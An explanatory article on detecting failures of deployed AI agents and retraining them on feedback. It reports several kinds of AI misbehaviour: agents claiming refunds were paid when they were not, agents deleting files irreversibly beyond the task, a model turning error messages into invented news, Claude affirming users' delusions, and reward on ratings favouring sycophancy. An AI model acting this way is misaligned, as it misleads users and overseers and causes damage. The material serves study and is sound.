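# Finding failures of deployed AI agents in production traffic, and training on user feedback and business metrics

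## How a deployed agent is recorded, rated and updated

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing a file or paying out money. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and find documents for their staff. A deployed agent's production traffic consists of real users' requests and the agent's replies and actions. Companies study this traffic to find where the agent fails. They can also train on it by turning users' reactions and business results into a score that the next version of the agent learns to increase.

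### One refund request

An online shop might have an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent's *harness*, the program around the model, gives the model this message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. On each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool, as in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test set for customer-service agents. The steps below adapt a refund task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents.

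| Step | What the log can hold |
|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Conversation number, agent version, text of the message |
| The agent checks the customer's identity | Name of the tool, its input, the result |
| The agent looks up the order | Order number, price ($60), delivery date |
| The agent reads the refund policy | The rule it retrieved: refunds up to $100 need no human approval |
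| The agent issues the refund | Amount, and a confirmation or an error from the payment system |
| The agent tells the customer and closes the ticket | Text of the reply, ticket status, length of the run |
| The customer reacts | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a follow-up message, a new ticket, or nothing |

Engineers call the full record of one run a *trace*. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *outcome*, which is the state of the shop's databases after the run. If the payment system rejects the refund but the agent still writes that the money is on its way, the trace ends with a friendly message and perhaps a thumbs-up for the promised refund, while the payment database holds no refund.

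How much of this a company can review later depends on its logging settings. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for software logs. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a record of an agent run should include the type of any error and, where available, the agent's version and the conversation number. OpenTelemetry also recommends recording token counts, which measure the length of the input and output text. The text of the messages is opt-in because it probably contains personal data. A shop that leaves the text out can see that a run finished and how long it was, but it cannot see the false promise.

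### The vocabulary of training

The next step uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing actions. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define it as a probability for each possible action, given the history and the current situation. In the broken headphones case, the shop's policy might assign a probability of 70% to checking the customer's identity, 25% to asking for the order number and 5% to fetching a human colleague.

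Training assigns a number, the *reward*, to an action or a run and updates the agent to increase it. For example, the reward might be 1 if the ticket stays closed for a week and 0 if the customer comes back. Because that outcome takes a week to observe and many customers never leave a rating, a company may train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a conversation and predicts the rating or the outcome. The company then uses the prediction as the reward. Meta trained a reward model on ratings from users of its chatbot.

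Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of the update as a product:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Ψ measures how well the action turned out, often relative to the average. If the agent handles the same kind of ticket four times, and two runs score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.5. Ψ is then +0.5 for the good runs, which become more likely, and −0.5 for the bad ones, which become less likely.

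This arithmetic assumes *on-policy data*, meaning data from the model version being updated. Once the shop has updated version 12 to version 13, the old conversations contain choices that version 13 might no longer make. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that a company using such methods must therefore release new versions and collect data in quick succession.

A *KL penalty* lowers the reward when a model drifts from the starting model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are). In a common form, training subtracts β · log(π / π₀) from the reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave a reply 2% and the trained model gives it 20%, the logarithm is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 a reward of 1 falls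 to 0.77. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now train without the penalty.

An *A/B test* compares two versions on live customers. The shop randomly assigns each customer to version 12 or 13 and counts, for instance, how many tickets reopen in each group. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than sampling noise must come from the version.

### From one version to the next

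These pieces form a loop in which the company serves a version of the agent, records traces and reactions, finds failures, builds a signal from them, updates the agent, tests the result and releases it. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a complete loop at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, whose agent can grant refunds and compensation. Keeta wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. It first trained that model on old conversations from the existing system, then let it serve part of the traffic.

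The model then learns from its own mistakes. An external AI model inspects conversations around the clock, and a review confirms each failure before anyone acts on it. The system then determines whether the model or something around it caused the failure. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the trace at the first wrong decision and constructs a verified correction. The model makes that decision again, while a copy of it that can see the diagnosis and the correction acts as its teacher. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's, using the corrected decision as the signal instead of a numerical reward. A new version must pass a simulated test, be competitive with GPT-5.4 in an online comparison and get a person's approval.

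Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases under inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, against 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to about level with it. Satisfaction is the safer measure, because inspection both selects the training examples and produces the failure rate, so a model can get better at what inspectors notice without customers noticing much difference. Before these rounds, training on old conversations had made the model complete many more simulated cases, but the model also produced more confirmed failures than either its untrained base or GPT-5.4. The training method also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues tried preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, on the same small set of corrections, the model began handing customers to a human at once and passed 15.1% of simulated cases.

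Retraining the weights is only one way to update an agent. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong item because the lookup tool returns orders in the wrong sequence, an engineer should fix the tool. If the instructions give an outdated return period, somebody should correct the prompt. Keeta sends such failures to the people responsible for the component. NVIDIA combined changing a component with training a model in an assistant for its own staff. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* that the company replaced the assistant's question router with a fine-tuned model about a tenth the size, which was 96% accurate and cut the delay by 70%.

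The remaining option is to update the agent's memory instead of its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stores short written lessons from past cases and retrieves them for similar ones. When the agent was told only whether it had handled each case correctly, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent that could only search the company's policy documents. When it received corrections after the fact, its success rate reached 2.6 times that baseline.

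### Annotators, simulations and real users

A training signal can come from three places, and the choice settles who gets to define a good answer.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Who decides what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Wages for every label | Often real conversations, but judged from outside | Whoever writes the guidelines |
| Simulated environments | High to build, low per run | Invented customers, imitation tools | Whoever writes the tasks and the pass rule |
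| Real use | Little per record, but customers bear the failures | Complete | Users through their reactions, the company through its figures |

Annotation is slow, and at Airbnb one model update on conventionally labelled data took three months. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support workers instead labelled the model's suggested replies as part of their normal work, which cut the cycle to weeks. Reviewers then checked the labels against what the workers had told customers. Agreement was 83% on which of two replies was better, compared with 64% for the conventional labels, and 92% on whether the model had used relevant documents, compared with 44%. Some of that gain may arise because people tend to prefer the reply they have just sent.

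The Brazilian bank Nubank tests new versions of its card-support agent on simulated customers before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. Versions of the current agent took 4.4 days each, compared with 21.2 for its predecessor, but the comparison is not fair, because the team did not yet have years of data on either agent and the two differ in scope as well as method. The simulated customers talk too much. Real customers typed 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% for simulated customers. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of four released versions, and a model that Nubank chose with its help raised the share of cases closed without a human by 8.8 percentage points in a live A/B test. These results support using simulation to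 screen versions before release. They give weaker support for training on simulated customers, because the agent would adapt to their habits, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people even in tests.

An agent can also fail under the pass rule despite helping the customer. In τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the one state the task's author specified and the agent's replies contain the required information. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

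Cursor argues for training its coding models on real users because this removes the need to simulate them. But data from real use can still be scarce. Shukla and colleagues had to work around limited feedback and privacy rules, even though NVIDIA's assistant serves more than 30,000 employees. Experiments are also riskier than in simulation, where bad answers harm no one. Gazi and colleagues stress that experiments on people can hurt them, burden them or drive them away.

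### Earlier systems that learned from their users

Search engines and recommender systems learned from clicks long before chatbots did. One lasting problem, as Behdin and colleagues observe, is that a recommender that keeps suggesting certain content changes the tastes it is meant to measure. Voice assistants had no clicks, so Amazon learned from customers repeating themselves. When Alexa misheard "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons", some customers gave up and others said it again more clearly. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues linked three months of such requests from millions of customers into chains. They counted a chain as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off or left after it could not help, and as a success otherwise. For each request, the system found the successful rewording that customers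 reached most often and substituted it before Alexa interpreted the words. The list of rewordings was refreshed daily without human labels, and defects fell by more than 30% in an A/B test. The system also learned to change requests for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five" to "Carter Four", probably because customers had settled for the older album while the newer one would not play. A follow-up from Amazon, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), addressed the fact that customers react to the rewordings once they are live, and a system that does not account for this gets worse over time.

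Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 to learn from visitors, though *BlenderBot 3* (2022) specifies training in large successive batches rather than live updates. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months to build BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of the participants had baited the bot or sent it abuse. Neither training on everything the bot had said nor training on the visitors' thumbs alone helped much. The improvement came from using a reward model to label all of the bot's messages as good or bad. Human judges rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good, up from 85.3%. The reward model was 80.7% accurate when trained on some 94,000 visitor reactions, 88.8% when trained on about 23,000 labels from paid crowdworkers, and 89.2% when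 trained on both with unreliable visitors filtered out. However, crowdworkers also supplied the answers for the accuracy test, so it measures how well each source predicts crowdworkers' opinions, which may differ from what visitors wanted.

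## Failures that benchmarks miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent passed. Companies test agents on benchmarks before release because they can repeat the tasks exactly and no customer is harmed when the agent makes a mistake. But benchmarks miss many failures that users encounter. Some are too rare to appear in a few hundred tasks. Others occur during testing, but the benchmark still counts the run as a pass.

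### Four kinds of failure

People use "failure" to mean four different things: the agent leaves the task undone, the user is dissatisfied, the agent does harm along the way (for example, by deleting something it had no need to touch), or the business loses money or a customer. One kind of failure often occurs without the others. For example, if a shop accepts returns for 30 days, its refund agent may correctly refuse a later return and leave the customer dissatisfied.

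| What happens | Task done? | Customer satisfied? | Harm along the way? | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises a refund, but the payment fails | No | Yes, for now | No | A second ticket, perhaps a lost customer |
| The agent pays the refund, but cancels the customer's other order to clear an error | Yes | Yes, until the other parcel fails to arrive | Yes | A lost sale |
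| The customer asks on day 45 and the agent refuses | Yes, under the shop's rules | No | No | Keeps the $60 |
| The customer asks on day 45 and the agent pays | No | Yes | No | Loses the $60 |

τ-bench checks only whether the agent did the task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examined how much that leaves out. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks, then rate the agent on qualities such as efficiency, the effort of answering its questions and whether they would use it again. The benchmark's pass-or-fail mark was largely unrelated to these ratings. The participants were paid and had no refund of their own at stake, so real customers may well react more strongly.

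### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that a test of n runs contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer in 1 run out of 10,000. The chance that this failure appears at least once in a 500-task benchmark is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 tasks. In a service with a million runs a day, the same failure happens about 100 times daily.

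A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent completes 500 runs without a wrong refund, the shop can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.6%. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean 6,000 wrong refunds a day.

Developers can anticipate some rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model produces a given bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets developers forecast failures over up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But they have to name the behaviour in advance, and the test queries have to resemble the real ones.

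Benchmarks often miss failures that occur in production. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to discard old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour's pause. A bug made it do this on every later turn instead of just once, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that runs every task straight through contains no such pause, so it cannot catch the bug however many tasks it has. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product, and engineers then needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

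### How real requests differ from test tasks

Real users also write shorter task descriptions than those in public benchmarks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built an internal benchmark called CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task description is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10. The agent therefore has to work out far more of what the developer wants and make much larger changes to the code.

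Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions a CursorBench task that consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In another task, a developer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with the system's logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in the tool that translates the code before it runs.

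Public benchmarks give more detailed instructions because their graders usually accept only a narrow set of solutions. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) argues that these benchmarks either penalise valid alternatives or add artificial requirements. Many also take their tasks from public code, which models may have seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. The tests were flawed for nearly 60% of the problems that models had failed to solve.

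### Faults in the serving system

A deployed model depends on routing rules, servers and compilers, any of which can fail while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. In late August, a faulty setting began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Another change that week exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded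 the most probable next word.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and finished rolling out the fixes on September 18. Its evaluations had not detected the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

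Even at the start, the routing error affected 1 request in 125, so it was not rare in the sense of the previous calculation, but noise made it hard to detect. On a 500-task benchmark with a pass rate of 75%, chance alone moves the score by about 2 percentage points. If each task takes one request, a fault in 0.8% of requests lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every answer it affects. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its production systems. Users caught this fault, but such evaluations might have caught it too.

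### Mistakes inside runs that pass

Most benchmarks score only the final outcome. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead went step by step through 2,518 traces of agents fixing software bugs, working at a computer's command line or analysing biological data. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each trace. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution.

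Two AI models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into 78 types. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of the mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes. These broad categories are more reliable than the 78 types, on which the two models often disagreed.

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. About 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct, so a person reading only the end of the trace would miss the failure. Agents recovered in 72% of runs in software tasks, where a failing test can expose an error, compared with 19% in command-line tasks. Noticing the mistake changed the recovery rate by no more than two percentage points.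 A refund agent probably resembles the command-line case, since a payment system will process an unjustified refund without returning an error.

Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions, most of which overwrote or deleted files or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs caused such damage, depending on which AI model judged them. At that rate, a 500-task benchmark could include several such runs and count them all as successes.

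People cannot read every long trace, so companies would like another model to find the mistakes. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of the traces and tested six large models on it. The best model identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs, and the best result on failed command-line runs was 32.3%. On the much shorter science runs, the best result was 63.2%, but there were only 38 failures.

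The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed at all, but they erred in opposite directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate how well current models can judge runs.

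The team also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, for the same job, using 1,904 labelled traces. On failed runs, the main part of its reward was the share of correct steps it left alone multiplied by the share of mistakes it caught. Calling every step correct would therefore score zero on this part, whereas averaging the two shares would have given 0.5.

Scout located mistakes more accurately than the large models, even in science, which it was not trained on. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the larger gain amounts to seven or eight of them. Choosing among attempts also requires that the company can discard the rest. A shop cannot let an agent issue five refunds and keep only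 the best one, but it could use Scout to flag suspicious runs for review.

### Silent incidents in one agent system

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, describe silent failures as departures from the intended behaviour that produce no clear error signal, such as choosing an irrelevant tool or leaving out a detail that the user asked for. They generated their traces for the study. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed such failures in the daily operation of a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which collect material, summarise it and send the result to the user. Over eight weeks, the assistant had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check reported normal operation. These incidents stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

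| Class | Incidents | Silent for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A malformed character stopped the monitoring program for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | Hours to days | For 2 days, a generic network error concealed an exhausted usage quota |
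| Invented content | 4 | Hours to days, in one case weeks | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped operational step or faulty diagnostic tool | 8 | Hours to 60 days | Backups failed for 60 days because the operating system blocked them, along with the tools for investigating |

The invented news analysis began when one malformed character made a request fail. A logging bug then put the error messages where the notes to be summarised should have been. The model wrote a confident account of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". An ordinary program would have passed on an error or nothing at all, and the user would have been more likely to notice the failure.

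People found about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, but that is weak evidence against the tests, because any failure they did catch never became a silent incident. Wu also examined whether the automatic audit that existed before each of 15 incidents could have caught it. The audit could not have fully caught any of them, but it could have given partial warning of two. Checks written afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring.

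These numbers come from one system with one attentive user. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system and draft the paper, and no outsider repeated the classification. Failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study are not counted, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days.

### Tests that imitate production

Testing before release can also reveal some of these failures. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in quality. After users complained about the product, engineers removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic could have run that evaluation before the release, but did so only after the complaints.

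A company can also build its benchmark from real sessions. For CursorBench, Cursor traces code its engineers have committed back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. The tasks keep the terse wording and size of real work, and because much of the code is private, models are less likely to have seen the answers. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. However, the comparison uses Cursor's own metrics, and Cursor sells some of the models being ranked.

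The method probably under-represents the worst failures, because if the agent botches a request and the engineer gives up, there may be no committed code to trace. The benchmark also lags behind what people ask for. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and repairing code. According to Cursor's changelog, version 3.1 added planning and code review, 3.2 added instruction following, and 4.0 added new long-running tasks. The best model scores 65.4% on version 4.1, the current one in December 2026, so the benchmark can still distinguish between stronger models. Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic, which catch agent versions whose output satisfies the grader but feels worse to developers.

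Simulated users can reproduce the back-and-forth of a conversation in large volumes. Nubank's simulator could generate the 30,000 runs from the earlier calculation in about two days. The volume helps only if simulated customers behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their human participants on an index of behaviour and ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 for similarity to one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave all their information at once. When the agent made an error, they quietly changed approach, whereas people would have objected. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

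Testing with simulated customers can underestimate an agent's performance as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* reports that on tasks the agent had never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with participants in the United States. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with these participants. Changing only the model that played the customer could move the overall success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

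Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with an average gap between simulated and real success rates of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%. The participants in both studies followed written instructions, so real customers may differ from simulated ones even more. A company that tested only on simulated customers could release this agent without learning that it fails some groups more often.

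## Searching production logs for failures

A company can also look for failures in its production traffic. With a million runs a day, people can read only a tiny share of the traces, so someone has to choose which ones. The log must also contain the evidence needed to recognize a failure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods differ in whether they record details such as messages between agents and the permissions behind each action. If the shop's log leaves out permissions, a reviewer can see that the agent paid a $500 refund but not that it lacked the authority to do so.

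### Choosing which traces to read

There are five common ways to choose traces, and each misses something.

| Traces to read | What the shop would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Common faults, and how common they are | Faults that affect one run in thousands |
| Complaints and thumbs-down | Missing refunds, once customers notice | Mistakes that customers like or never notice |
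| Behavioural signs of trouble, such as tool errors or repeated questions | Lookups that time out, customers who ask three times | A refund that goes smoothly to the wrong person |
| Traces flagged by a model that checks for a named failure | Promised refunds with no matching payment | Failures that nobody thought to name |
| Clusters of similar machine-written summaries | A recurring problem that nobody had named | One-off failures, and details that the summaries omit |

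Random sampling is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails, but it is slow at finding rare failures. If a failure affects 1 conversation in 1,300, a reviewer has to read about 65,000 random conversations to collect 50 examples.

Complaints and behavioural signs narrow the search with little effort. Amazon, for example, looked for Alexa customers who repeated themselves. But silent failures produce no such signs. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* gives the example of a retail assistant that recommends changing an order before checking whether the order is eligible. Signs of failure can also flag an agent that is working well, because a burst of tool errors may come from a broken payment system.

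A model-based classifier reads each trace and compares it with a written description of a failure. It can catch the skipped eligibility check if someone has described that rule.

Clustering does not require a description of the failure in advance. A model first writes a short summary of each trace. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm such as k-means then divides the summaries into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A model then describes what the members of each group have in common. Because k-means puts every summary into some group, a unique failure ends up among conversations about something else, and the group's description will probably not mention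 it.

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, can also select a varied sample of conversations. It does this by dropping repetitive messages using MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap. Reviewers then see more kinds of request per hour, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from the sample because it under-represents common requests.

### A search through 1.5 million Claude conversations

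*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combined random sampling, classifiers and clustering. The team, half of it from Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They call the first risk *reality distortion potential*. "Potential" is an important qualifier because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did.

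The search had four stages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks. It also graded four circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude. Its instructions were to weigh how often the problem occurred, how much was at stake, how confident Claude sounded and whether the user objected. For example, telling a user once that a neighbour may well be spying through the television counts as moderate, while supporting, over 40 messages, a user's belief that her husband is poisoning her counts as severe. Role-play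 does not count if the user knows it is role-play.

In the third stage, Opus summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation. In the fourth stage, the researchers clustered these summaries with k-means, and a model described each cluster using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers could therefore study the patterns without reading the raw conversations.

Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 of the conversations, or 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two risks were severe less often, but each still reached that level in more than 0.01% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

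The team analysed 132 clusters covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Claude most often went wrong by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. In one cluster, users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were targeting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Most of the conversations became more extreme as they went on, so a reviewer who read only the opening messages would underestimate the problem.

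Clustering also revealed a grading mistake. Opus was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in some of the conversations it flagged, users made Claude address them as "Master".

### How far to trust the 0.076%

To check the grades, a person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 grades to compare. Opus chose the same level as the person 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same level slightly more often (75.7%) but came within one level less often (90.3%).

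A separate test of the first stage ran both Haiku and the full grading on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku discarded 11.7% of the conversations that Opus graded as moderate or severe on at least one of the three risks. Later stages could not recover these, so the full search probably missed some such conversations too.

These checks support the broad patterns better than the exact rate. "Within one level" counts a moderate case graded as severe as a success, but the 0.076% depends on the boundary between moderate and severe. The 50 conversations were all in English, and the team deliberately included many that looked severe, so they are weak evidence of how often Opus raises a false alarm on an ordinary conversation. The paper reports no false-alarm rate. The 1,140 severe cases are only about 1% of the 110,233 conversations that Opus graded, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would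 produce nearly as many cases even if none were real. The detailed cluster descriptions make it unlikely that none were real, but those descriptions also come from AI models.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and that some cluster summaries did not match the conversations in the cluster. They present the results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement. The rates may also differ for other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

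The search was also limited because it examined each conversation alone. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never return to say so.

### Failures that users rate highly

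The same team graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, as did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. That share fell well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, where users often expressed regret.

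Reviewing thumbs-down conversations would therefore find fewer of these failures than reviewing the same number of randomly chosen rated conversations. Reading more complaints would not solve this, because the people affected are often pleased with the conversation.

The finding does not prove that users like the distortion itself. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings are also not typical users. The grader may also contribute to the pattern. If Opus tends to flag warm, agreeable conversations as distorted, the flagged group will contain many conversations that users enjoyed for other reasons. The pattern held across all topics, so it does not come simply from people rating conversations about relationships higher than conversations about code.

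If a company rewarded its model for thumbs-up ratings, it could push the model towards the same failures. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had this bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke the problem, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The share of problematic choices barely changed as the number of replies to choose from increased. Unlike the ratings, the reward model did not favour problematic replies, but it did not select against them either.

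### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. The share of its alarms that are correct, called its *precision*, is

precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

Here p is the share of conversations with the failure, r is the detector's *recall* (the share of real failures it catches), and f is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags.

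At the study's rate of 0.076%, a million conversations would include 760 severe cases. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. A second hypothetical check then examines everything the detector flagged and keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 684 | 9,992 | 6% |
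| After the second check | 616 | 500 | 55% |

Only about 6% of the first detector's alarms are correct. The second check removes enough alarms to make human review practical. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need about 890 hours to review all the first detector's alarms, but 93 hours to review those left after the second check.

This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both models misclassify horror stories as real delusions, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. Evidence from outside the conversation, where it exists, is better than a second model's check. If an agent promised a refund, for example, the shop can look in the payment database to see whether it was issued.

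Focusing on riskier traffic also makes alarms more accurate. In a group of conversations where 2% contain the failure, 65% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, even if it were used alone. But a company that searches only conversations about relationships will miss the same failure in other conversations.

Human review of the alarms removes false ones, but it cannot recover the 144 severe cases that one of the two checks missed. Those cases are among almost a million other conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The Claude team therefore ran the full grading on conversations that Haiku would have discarded. This test shows where Haiku and Opus disagree, but it can't find failures that both models miss.

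False alarms matter even more when a company trains on the flagged traces. If a reviewer marks a correct refund refusal as a failure and supplies a "correction", the next version learns to pay refunds it should refuse. Keeta guards against this by requiring a review to confirm each failure. But confirming that a run failed does not show where the mistake happened, and even the best models on TRAVERSE usually could not find the mistake in long runs.

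### From failed traces to a retrained model

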